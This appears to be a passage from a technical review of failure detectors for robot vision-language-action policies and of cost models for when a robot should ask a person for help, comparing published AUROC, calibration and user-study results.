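Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee further because, as with KnowNo, a stricter limit needs more examples. A 5 percent limit needs at least 19 runs, but Sentinel's chair test had ten, and several of FAIL-Detect's tests on real robot arms used 12 to 18 to calculate the quantile h.

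How a monitor combines its checks also affects the bound on its false alarm rate. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores pass their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone. Sentinel and VLA-FAIL raise an alarm when either check does, so two checks that each permit 5 percent could together raise false alarms in up to 10 percent of successful runs. Sentinel's VLM check has no proven limit on false alarms.

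A similar bound on missed failures would require recorded failures, and it would hold only for new failures that resemble them. For example, a threshold set using recordings of dropped bowls would not limit how often the detector misses a robot putting the right bowl on the wrong shelf.

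## Reading failure from inside the robot's own model, 2025 and 2026

Each time a VLA predicts movements, its layers compute thousands of numbers called activations. Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 read these activations during a run to estimate whether it is going wrong. They rely on different failures, such as dropping a bowl and putting it on the wrong shelf, looking more alike in the activations than on camera.

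### A region where failures gather

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues recorded the last-layer activations of π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that outputs its movements as tokens, as it performed the ten simulated, multi-step household tasks in LIBERO-10. A program then plotted each set of activations as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar sets close together. The program had no information about which runs had failed.

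Whatever task the robot was doing, points from failing runs gathered in one region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one run, the points stayed outside it until the robot dropped a pot, then moved in. The policy kept issuing movements after the pot fell, but the activations behind them had changed. In a successful run, the points never entered the zone.

Results were less clear for other models. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its movements usually became unstable and the arm ended up in odd positions outside the camera's view. The zone may therefore partly reflect strange arm positions, not failure in general. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake in particular positions, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real arm doing 13 varied tasks, the map did not clearly separate good runs from bad ones.

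### Training a detector on the outcome of each run

SAFE trains a small network to find the difference, so it does not depend on a tidy map. It has two versions, both with only one or two layers:

- SAFE-MLP gives each new set of activations a value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up. If the first four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the failure score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 1.0 and 1.9.
- SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

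A person marks only whether each run succeeded. Training then raises the failure score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one. The alarm threshold changes during the run and comes from successful runs, as in FAIL-Detect. Training takes less than a minute, and each reading takes less than a millisecond.

The researchers trained SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others. On LIBERO-10, they held out three of the ten tasks. They compared scores at the length of the shortest run of each task, so that a monitor could not do well just by counting elapsed time. On the real arm, they held out three of 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures. The table gives the AUROC of SAFE-MLP and of whichever rival did best on the new tasks:

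| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP, training tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | Best rival, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Copy of π0, SimplerEnv simulator | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 on new tasks in simulation. The best rival differed from row to row, and the highest average for any single rival was 0.74. The real-arm results matter most for a robot that will meet unfamiliar tasks, and there the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64. SAFE-MLP's lead over the best rival was also smaller than the variation between different choices of held-out tasks.

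In one test on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP flagged about 40 percent of π0-FAST's failures at its first reading. The robot had barely moved by then, so the score must partly reflect the difficulty of the task or starting scene. Such an early alarm could be useful, since asking for help is easier before the robot starts than halfway through. But a monitor that has learned which scenes are hard may also interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

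When SAFE used thresholds from familiar tasks on new ones, its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

### Finding the moment when a run went wrong

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, so the network trains on some wrong labels. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE still labels the grasp a failure. Having people mark the exact moment of each mistake would solve this, but it takes a lot of work.

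*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes a detector that finds the moment from the outcome alone. Like SAFE-LSTM, it gives each step a score between 0 and 1. It has two training rules:

1. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. If the margin is 1.0, the failed run peaks at 0.7 and the successful run peaks at 0.4, the penalty is 1.0 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. The rule doesn't specify where in the failed run the peak should come.
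2. The program treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure. The average score from that point on should exceed the average before it by another margin. With scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the sharpest rise comes at the fourth step. The averages are 0.13 before it and 0.70 from there on, so a margin of 0.5 gives no penalty.

The second rule makes sense only once the scores carry some information, so training begins with the first rule alone. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the first rule alone reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5 percent, averaged over familiar and new tasks. The second rule alone reached 57.9 percent, and both together reached 84.3 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first rule, which compares the peaks of different runs.

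The researchers also trained a version that applied the failure label to every step, and it did about 19 points worse. This gap overstates the new detector's benefit over SAFE, because SAFE-MLP also uses whole-run labels and its average with OpenVLA was only about four points lower than the new detector's.

On new tasks, the detector had the highest balanced accuracy in every setting:

| Policy and test, new tasks only | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Best other rival |
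|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 83% | 78% | 69% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 71% | 64% | 70% |
| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 91% | 80% | 71% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 97% | 88% | 84% |

Its lead in VLABench was within the variation between repeated tests. SAFE-MLP did better on cube tasks from training, with 99 percent against 97. Both methods did far better on this real arm than SAFE had on Gu and colleagues' 13 tasks, which ranged from closing a door to unfolding a cloth. The tasks here came in two groups, so the new ones were probably more like those in training.

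A VLM, Qwen3-VL, also judged the run after each frame. It reached 71 percent, compared with the detector's 84 percent, and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, compared with the detector's thousandth of a second. But a single frame judged a failure flagged the whole run, so the VLM had many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Measuring how much of the task is left

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek both need recorded failures for training. Bhardwaj and colleagues built Progress Probes, a monitor that trains only on successful runs. It estimates how much of the task remains and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule.

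The training labels need no human work. If a successful run lasts T steps, the share remaining at step t is

remaining(t) = 1 − t ÷ T

A linear probe then learns to predict this share from the policy's activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Because the probe does little calculation of its own, it can predict progress well only if the activations already contain that information in a simple form.

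During a run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length, μ:

score(t) = estimated share remaining − (1 − t ÷ μ)

Suppose successful runs last 100 steps on average:

| Situation | Step | Expected share remaining | Probe's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on its way to the microwave | 60 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Bowl dropped, gripper empty | 60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
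| Slow run, almost finished | 150 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would flag the dropped bowl and ignore the normal run. It would also flag the slow run, although the probe estimates that the robot has nearly finished. After step 100, the expected share is negative and keeps falling, so the score keeps rising unless the estimate falls as fast. The score therefore depends partly on elapsed time, which alone will separate many failed runs from successful ones if failed runs last longer. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report how well a monitor that only counted steps would do, so it is unclear how much the activations contribute.

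Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the policy's activations carry more information than those of other models. Probes on π0.5 accounted for 83 percent of the variation in progress during successful runs, compared with 69 percent for probes on PaliGemma, the VLM π0.5 was built from, and 63 percent for probes on Robometer. In failure detection, the AUROCs were 0.93 for π0.5, 0.88 for PaliGemma and 0.61 for Robometer. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that learning to move a robot teaches a model to represent when it is entering a failure. But PaliGemma came close without that training, so much of the signal may come from a general understanding of the images and instruction, or from elapsed time.

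### How the main monitors compare

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their probe with most of the monitors that other groups had built, all watching the same policy, π0.5. In simulation, they used 600 runs of six tasks, half of them failures. They also marked by hand when each failure began, so that they could test whether a monitor separated good moments from bad ones as well as good runs from bad runs. For the last column, they trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, in all 20 combinations. The figures are AUROCs:

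| Monitor | Trained on failures | Whole runs | Single moments | Whole runs, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | – |
| Progress Probes | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 |
| FAIL-Detect on camera images | No | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
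| FIPER's novelty score | No | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 |
| FIPER's entropy score | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| Robometer, without retraining | Yes | 0.779 | 0.666 | – |
| STAC | No | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.482 |

On tasks from training, the probe performed nearly as well as monitors trained on 300 additional failed runs. On new tasks, it matched the best of those monitors at judging whole runs, while the performance of the novelty scores fell sharply. The probe was weaker at judging single moments, which matters for deciding when to ask a person for help.

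A monitor's score can depend heavily on the policy being monitored. STAC did no better than guessing here, but in Gu and colleagues' tests it was the best monitor on new tasks for π0-FAST, whose failures were mostly erratic movements. With π0, it was again close to guessing.

The researchers also set each threshold so that the monitor raised false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, then measured how many failures it had detected at different points:

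| Monitor | Detected by a quarter of the run | By half | By three quarters | By the end | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer, retrained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 |
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
| Robometer, without retraining | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 |

For the probe, this means about 15 false alarms in 300 successful runs and 108 missed failures in 300 failed ones. It had raised an alarm by the halfway point in only 57 of the failed runs. SAFE-MLP detected the most failures but took the longest to detect them, and its AUROC of 0.930 doesn't show this main weakness.

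### An average that changes the ranking

On a real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran six tasks 20 times each, with ten successes and ten failures per task. They report each monitor's AUROC for single moments in each task, followed by a column that they describe as the average across the six tasks. For monitors tested on familiar tasks, that column does not equal the average of the task figures:

| Monitor | Published average, familiar tasks | Average of the six task figures | Average, new tasks |
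|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, retrained | 0.75 | 0.70 | – |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robometer, without retraining | 0.70 | 0.66 | – |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| FIPER's novelty score | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| FIPER's entropy score | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| FAIL-Detect on camera images | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
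| STAC | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The probe ranks first and FAIL-Detect on activations fifth in the published averages. When the averages are recalculated, FAIL-Detect ranks first, the probe second, and SAFE-MLP drops from third to eighth. The researchers may have pooled the moments from all six tasks before calculating one AUROC, but they do not mention doing so. They also claim that the probe scored highest on a task with stacked utensils, but it scored 0.81 and the retrained Robometer scored 0.88.

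The averages for new tasks are correct, and the probe leads clearly, with 0.81 against 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. But much of that lead comes from one task, pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. The probe scored 0.84 on it when the task was new and 0.26 when it was familiar, which is odd because training on a task shouldn't make a monitor so much worse at it. If the probe had scored 0.26 both times, its average on new tasks would have been 0.71, barely ahead of FAIL-Detect.

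### What the coffee beans reveal

Bhardwaj and colleagues offer two reasons for the low score on coffee beans. A spill can happen by chance even when the robot makes the same movement that succeeded in training, and a few spilled beans take up only a small part of the image. The activations may therefore change too little to give a warning.

Before the spill, the activations can reveal that the robot is tilting the bag badly, but not which way a bean will bounce. The direction of the bounce is aleatoric uncertainty, which a better reading of the model won't remove. After the spill, the activations can reflect it only if it shows up in the policy's inputs. If the beans are too small to see or hidden behind the bag, nothing about them reaches the model, so a more sensitive probe would not help, though more cameras might.

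A progress monitor can also miss spills, because they don't put the robot behind schedule. A robot that spills ten beans can finish pouring on time, and its estimated share of the task remaining will fall as it does in a successful run. The same is true of any harm done on the way to the goal, such as knocking a cup off the counter while carrying the bowl.

These reasons would explain a score near 0.5, but 0.26 means the monitor usually ranked bad moments below good ones. FAIL-Detect scored 0.74 on the same task using activations from the same policy, so the activations seem to have contained some evidence of the spills that the progress probe may have missed. With only 20 runs, neither score is precise.

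### Training on the moments before failure

A spill may happen without warning, but a robot that reaches for the wrong object shows some sign of trouble before it fails. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes VLA-TuG, a monitor that tries to detect failures before they happen. Its developers argue that a network trained on activations from after a failure learns to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail.

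Training VLA-TuG first required knowing when each failure began. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the earliest moment in the video of each failed run when the mistake became apparent. If there was no single mistake, as when the robot got stuck, Gemini marked the moment when a person would have taken over. This cost about one cent per failed run. VLA-TuG was then trained with every step up to that moment marked as a failure and everything after it left out.

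On LIBERO-X, a simulated test with 218 tasks, this way of marking the steps worked better than three others. Marking the whole failed run, as SAFE does, or marking only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure gave clearly worse early detection. Marking those 2.4 seconds and everything after the failure did worst. On LIBERO-10, the differences were mostly small.

This result seems to conflict with Hide-and-Seek, which treats normal steps before a failure as noise in the labels, but the two papers measured different things. Balanced accuracy gives credit for an alarm at any time, while VLA-TuG counted only alarms that came at or before the marked failure. In VLA-TuG's LIBERO-X runs, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37 percent of failures, so the mistake may have been present in the activations from the first steps.

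Their main measure is the area under the curve that plots this early detection rate against the false-alarm rate, up to a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. A perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that flagged runs at random as soon as they began would score 20. On new tasks, with π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T as the policies, the scores were:

| Test, new tasks only | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
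| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47 | 51 | 39 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks with familiar skills | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47 | 41 | 46 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 26 | 25 | 20 |

VLA-TuG's advantage was greatest on skills the monitor had never seen, such as pressing a button. On new tasks with the real arm, all three monitors performed about as well as random flagging. VLA-TuG's one-point lead there disappeared when the researchers moved the marked failure times one second later.

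### Naming the kind of failure

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp, a wrong object or a stuck robot. The researchers merged the rarest kinds before scoring, then averaged the accuracy across the remaining kinds, so that always guessing the most common one would score no better than chance.

On new LIBERO-X tasks, the monitor's first choice was right in 20 to 26 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for guessing. The right choice was among its top three in 56 to 60 percent of cases, compared with about 43 percent for guessing. On the real arm, its first choice was right 54 percent of the time on familiar tasks but only 22 percent of the time on new ones, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

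A help request that named the monitor's first choice would therefore be wrong about three times in four on new tasks. The developers suggest instead using all three candidates to choose a response, for example by preparing for the most dangerous one. They show runs in which the alarm paused the policy, a program or person moved the gripper towards the target, and the robot then succeeded. They did not measure how often this works.

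### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

Because VLA-TuG's developers have recorded failures with marked times, they can set a threshold that limits both kinds of error. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and a minimum early detection rate, β. The method, Learn-then-Test, then looks for thresholds that meet both targets:

1. It lists 181 possible thresholds.
2. For each one, it counts the false alarms in successful calibration runs and the early alarms in failed ones.
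3. It calculates how likely such good results would be if the threshold actually missed one of the targets.
4. It accepts the threshold only if that probability is very low for both targets.
5. Among the accepted thresholds, it picks the one with the most early alarms. If it accepts none, it abstains, and the developer learns that the monitor cannot meet the targets.

If many thresholds are tested on the same runs, one is likely to look good by luck. The method therefore tests them in a fixed order from 40 starting points and stops each sequence at the first rejection. It divides its permitted 10 percent chance of error equally among the 40 sequences, so each test must reach a probability of 0.0025 or less.

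The calibration is strict. For example, with 80 successful and 100 failed calibration runs, and targets of at most 20 percent false alarms and at least 35 percent early detection, a threshold passes the false-alarm test with six false alarms but not with seven. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would produce six or fewer only about 0.18 percent of the time. To pass the early-detection test, the threshold must catch at least 50 of the 100 failures early.

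If new runs resemble the calibration runs, the chosen threshold meets both targets with a probability of at least 90 percent. The researchers checked this in 14 tests on LIBERO-X, which differed in the tasks held out or in how they divided the data. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every test in which the method accepted a threshold. On new tasks, the guarantee no longer applies, but the targets still held fairly often. The last two columns are for conformal thresholds, which limit only false alarms:

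| False-alarm limit | Early detection target | Tests with an accepted threshold | False-alarm limit held | Early detection target held | Limit held, one conformal threshold | Limit held, time-varying conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
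| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, the bounds on both errors held on new tasks in up to 86 percent of runs, against at most 21 percent for the rivals. The 86 percent covers only the false-alarm limit and comes from six of the seven tests in which the method accepted a threshold. It abstained in the other seven. The time-varying conformal threshold reached 29 percent at the 15 percent limit, above the 21 percent given for the rivals. Both conformal methods did even better at the 10 percent limit, where Learn-then-Test accepted no threshold.

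Abstaining is useful because a conformal method would have set a threshold anyway, and a developer might have trusted it. But the comparison favours VLA-TuG because its figures leave out the tests where it abstained, while the conformal figures cover all 14.

Learn-then-Test also stays within its false-alarm limits partly by raising fewer alarms. At the 15 percent limit, it had an average false-alarm rate of 10 percent on new tasks and detected 27 percent of failures early, while the single conformal threshold had an average false-alarm rate of 26 percent and detected 51 percent of failures early. A developer could probably get some of the same effect by choosing a stricter conformal limit.

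### The chance that an alarm is real

Limiting both errors makes it possible to work out how often an alarm will be correct. Let π be the share of runs that fail. In a large number of runs, at least a share π × β are failures that trigger an early alarm, and at most (1 − π) × α are successes that trigger a false one. Therefore

P(failure, given an alarm) ≥ πβ ÷ (πβ + (1 − π)α)

A conformal limit on false alarms alone cannot give such a bound.

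About 58 percent of the LIBERO-X calibration runs failed. With α = 20 percent and β = 35 percent, at least about 71 percent of alarms should be real. Across all the targets, this lower bound ranged from 58 to 71 percent. It held in every accepted test on familiar tasks and in 70 to 100 percent of those on new tasks. Most of the exceptions came from new tasks on which the robot's failure rate differed from its rate in calibration.

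The same targets give a much weaker bound for a more reliable robot. If the robot fails in 20 of 100 runs, the targets guarantee only seven early alarms for real failures and allow 16 false ones, so the bound falls to 30 percent. If it fails in five of 100 runs, the bound is about 8 percent, or one correct alarm in 12.

The monitor should usually do better than this worst case. On familiar tasks, with these targets, it detected 58 percent of failures early and raised false alarms in about 10 percent of successes. At those rates, if a robot failed in five of 100 runs, the monitor would still raise three or four false alarms for every correct one.

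## Deciding whether a request is worth the interruption

A monitor that raises three or four false alarms for every correct one can still be useful if failures are expensive and answering an alarm is cheap. A robot that weighs these costs asks for help when

p × h × F > c

A robot should ask for help when p × h × F > c, where p is the chance that it will fail without help, h is the chance that help would prevent the failure, F is the loss from the failure, and c is the loss from the interruption. Suppose a broken glass bowl takes 20 minutes to sweep up and replace, a request takes someone two minutes, and help works four times in five. The robot should ask if its chance of failing is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or 12.5 percent. If the bowl is plastic and takes one minute to pick up, the robot should never ask, because even a certain failure would take less time than the request.

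*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces a version of this rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow's classifier declines when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. This is the rule above with h equal to 1, which assumes that whoever takes over always succeeds.

All four quantities are uncertain. A monitor's score is not a probability, so developers have to calibrate it to get p. The chance that help works is harder to estimate, because it depends on who answers and how soon, and because developers rarely see how the same run would have gone without help. One cost may be a burned hand and the other a few minutes of an operator's time, and Franc and colleagues give such mismatched units as a reason why costs can be difficult to set. The time a request takes is easy to measure,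 but its cost also includes the helper's irritation and loss of concentration.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet of robots attempts 10,000 tasks a day and, without help, would fail 200 of them (2 percent) and complete the other 9,800. The probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested detected 64 percent of failures when it raised false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. At those rates, it would raise 128 real alarms and 490 false ones a day, so about one alarm in five would be real. It would miss the other 72 failures.

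The table compares this with a stricter and a looser threshold, using invented but plausible rates for the same monitor:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Silent failures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 40% | 1% | 80 | 98 | 120 | 45% |
| As tested | 64% | 5% | 128 | 490 | 72 | 21% |
| Looser | 85% | 20% | 170 | 1,960 | 30 | 8% |

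Moving from the stricter threshold to the tested one catches 48 more failures and adds 392 false alarms. Moving from the tested threshold to the looser one catches 42 more failures and adds 1,470 false alarms. If a request takes two minutes and help works 80 percent of the time, the first move saves time overall when a failure takes up more than about 23 minutes of someone's time. The second saves time only when a failure takes up more than 90 minutes.

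A looser alarm threshold is worth using only if the alarms it adds save more time than they take. The tested threshold adds 440 alarms to those from a stricter one, and only 11 percent of the added alarms are real. If a failure loses 20 minutes, the added alarms save about 1.7 minutes each on average but take two, so the operator would do better with the stricter threshold. The average over all alarms at the tested threshold, 3.3 minutes saved, hides this loss.

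An 80 percent chance that help works is also optimistic, because this monitor's alarms tend to come late in the run.

### Learning what a request costs and who will answer

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, used data to estimate the burden of asking for help. Their robot arm picks up bites of food with a fork for people who cannot feed themselves. It has six ways to use the fork, and it can ask the person which one to try.

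To learn how burdensome such questions are, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 other people. Participants did sums or transcribed videos while a "robot" interrupted them, and they rated their workload after each question. A model trained on these ratings predicts the workload of the next question from its type, its difficulty and the earlier questions.

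The robot asks when

optimistic estimate for the second-best action − pessimistic estimate for the best action > w × predicted workload

where w sets how much workload matters. For example, the robot may estimate that its best way of picking up a carrot works 80 percent of the time and its second-best 60 percent, each give or take 5 points. The left side is then 0.65 − 0.75, or −0.10, and the robot acts. With an unfamiliar banana, the estimates might be 60 and 50 percent, each give or take 30 points. The left side is now 0.80 − 0.30, or 0.50, and the robot asks unless the weighted workload is at least that high.

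If the robot is sure that all six actions will fail, the gap is small and the robot does not ask. That makes sense here because the person can only choose among the same six actions, so h is close to zero.

In a test with 19 people, the robot mostly asked about banana slices and picked up carrots and cantaloupe on its own. Its success rate was 26 percent higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it added 47 percent less workload than one that always asked. Only one participant, who had multiple sclerosis, had a severe mobility limitation. This person rated the workload as low under every method, perhaps because they often ask for help in daily life. A robot that learns from other people how burdensome its questions are may therefore misjudge the burden on the person it serves.

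The value of asking also depends on whether anyone will help. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) studied this in an online virtual office in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*. In the first experiment, 140 people played an IT worker hurrying between rooms while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to its destination. They helped with only 29 percent of the 1,260 requests.

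The researchers fitted a formula that predicts whether a person will help from how busy they are, how often the robot has recently asked them, and a personal helpfulness score. For a person of average helpfulness, it gives these chances:

| Helper's situation | Robot asked at one of the last five meetings | Robot asked at all five |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and finish their own task | 24% | 11% |
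| Just enough time for their own task | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests did not put off people with free time, but they made busy people much less likely to help.

In a second experiment, with 100 people, the robot used this formula to decide whom to ask. It gained 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request. Without help, it picked one of 31 rooms at random. With these figures, a request in a single meeting is worthwhile if the chance of getting help is above about 21 percent. The robot should therefore ask an average person who has free time, but not one who is rushing. The robot also planned ahead, so it could ask a stranger partly to learn how helpful they were.

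Over 20 meetings, a robot that considered differences between people, how busy they were and past requests made 7.8 requests on average, and people turned down 3.9 of them. A version that ignored differences between people made 9.6 requests, of which people turned down 6.4. A version that ignored busyness and past requests made 10.4, of which people turned down 6.9. The first robot got slightly more help than the others with fewer requests.

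The virtual robot had exact data on how busy each person was, but a real robot would have to estimate this from signs such as walking speed. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that a robot that seeks out helpful people could put more of the burden on women, since earlier research suggests people expect women to be more helpful.

### A robot that predicts both its own progress and the value of help

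Even when a person responds to a robot's request, their help may make no difference. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict both whether it needed help and whether help would be useful. The robot explores tunnels and other rough places, and a remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on its map.

The training data came from 134 simulated exploration runs in which operators had sometimes stepped in. The researchers added interventions generated by a model of 27 people's behaviour and cut the data into over 99,000 sequences of 100 steps. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded decisions and their results without trying new ones. Their version lowers its estimates for decisions that are rare in the recordings, because the data contain little evidence about them.

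A network receives the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. It has three outputs:

- The first estimates the total future reward of asking and of carrying on, which decides whether the robot asks.
- The second predicts, from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make alone. The training labels come from stretches in which it was not following a person's waypoint.
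- The third predicts, from 0 to 1, how helpful an intervention would be. The labels come from how much new area the robot explored after past interventions.

The two predictions correspond roughly to p and h in the rule, but the robot does not multiply them. They serve as extra training targets that push the network to represent what matters for the decision. The reward is:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
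| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, a person steps in and the area grows | 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−gain)) |
| The robot asks, a person steps in and the area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody steps in and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody steps in and it stays stuck | +1 |

In the third row, "gain" is the increase in explored area. A gain of 1 scores 8.3 points and a gain of 5 scores 10.9, close to the maximum of 11. The formula subtracts nothing for the operator's time when progress follows, even if the robot would have made that progress alone. To measure how much the help contributed, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

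They compared the learned policy with three others:

- The fixed rule asks if the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explores nothing new in 10.
- The score rule uses the network's two predictions directly. It asks if predicted progress is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2.
- The contextual bandit, adapted from Banerjee and colleagues' baseline, learns from the same data and reward but judges each decision separately, without considering its effect on later ones.

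Each policy ran 100 times in simulation, half with waypoints modelled on experts and half with waypoints modelled on novices:

| Policy | Area explored, expert help | Area explored, novice help | Area per alert, expert help | Area per alert, novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 m² | 190 m² | 8.3 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Score rule | 219 m² | 205 m² | 14.6 m² | 10.8 m² |
| Contextual bandit | 224 m² | 206 m² | 16.8 m² | 13.2 m² |
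| Learned policy without the two predictions | 220 m² | 199 m² | 17.4 m² | 14.8 m² |
| Learned policy | 232 m² | 217 m² | 21.1 m² | 16.7 m² |

The learned policy explored only 3 to 5 percent more than the bandit, and without the two predictions it explored slightly less than the bandit, so planning ahead was not enough on its own. The learned policy had a clearer advantage in recovery time, the time from an alert until the robot was exploring well again. With novice help, recovery took 41 seconds, compared with 57 for the bandit and 101 for the fixed rule.

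Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had found, so they could not watch it all the time.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
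| Recovery time | – | 14 s | 11 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The robot explored 14 percent more with the learned policy than with the fixed rule and interrupted people about a third less often. Roughly four alerts per session still led to no intervention or no progress, compared with nine under the fixed rule. The differences in recovery time and trust could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed rule easy to understand because it reacts to visible signs such as the robot stopping.

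The researchers tested the score rule and the bandit only in simulation, where the operator always responded at once. The study with real people therefore shows that the learned policy beats a simple timer, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is needed to do so.

### Asking before the damage is done

In a run that is going wrong, p usually rises while h falls. Once the robot has dropped a glass bowl, for example, p × h is close to zero, even though the monitor may be more confident than ever that the run is failing.

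Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, addressed part of this problem for simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot can get into a state it cannot reverse, for example by pushing a mug off the table, and then needs a person to reset the scene. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognize these states and assigns a very low value to any action that leads to one, so the robot learns to avoid them.

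People have to label some of the states as reversible or irreversible, but a binary search keeps the number small. Suppose a run has 1,000 states and the mug fell at some point. A person first says whether the mug was still within reach at state 500. If it was, the next question is about state 750, and if not, about state 250. About ten answers are enough to label the whole run, because the states are reversible until the mug falls and irreversible afterward.

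PAINT needed 80 resets while learning to move a mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or about one for every 25,000 steps. In a maze, it needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states.

The robot tries to avoid irreversible states, but it asks for a reset only when the classifier estimates a less than 50 percent chance that its current state is reversible. Asking after the fact suits training, where someone can put the mug back, but it would be too late if the robot had broken a glass bowl.

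To ask for help earlier, a robot would need to estimate its chance of soon entering an irreversible state. SQRL, another method in the comparison, learns this estimate and uses it to steer the robot away from danger, but it needed a label for every step in the maze. An early warning would also have to be accurate about states near the danger. PAINT's classifier marked some harmless parts of the maze as irreversible. This helped training by keeping the robot away from areas it didn't need, but in a home the same mistake would cause unnecessary requests for help.

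### How false alarms change the response

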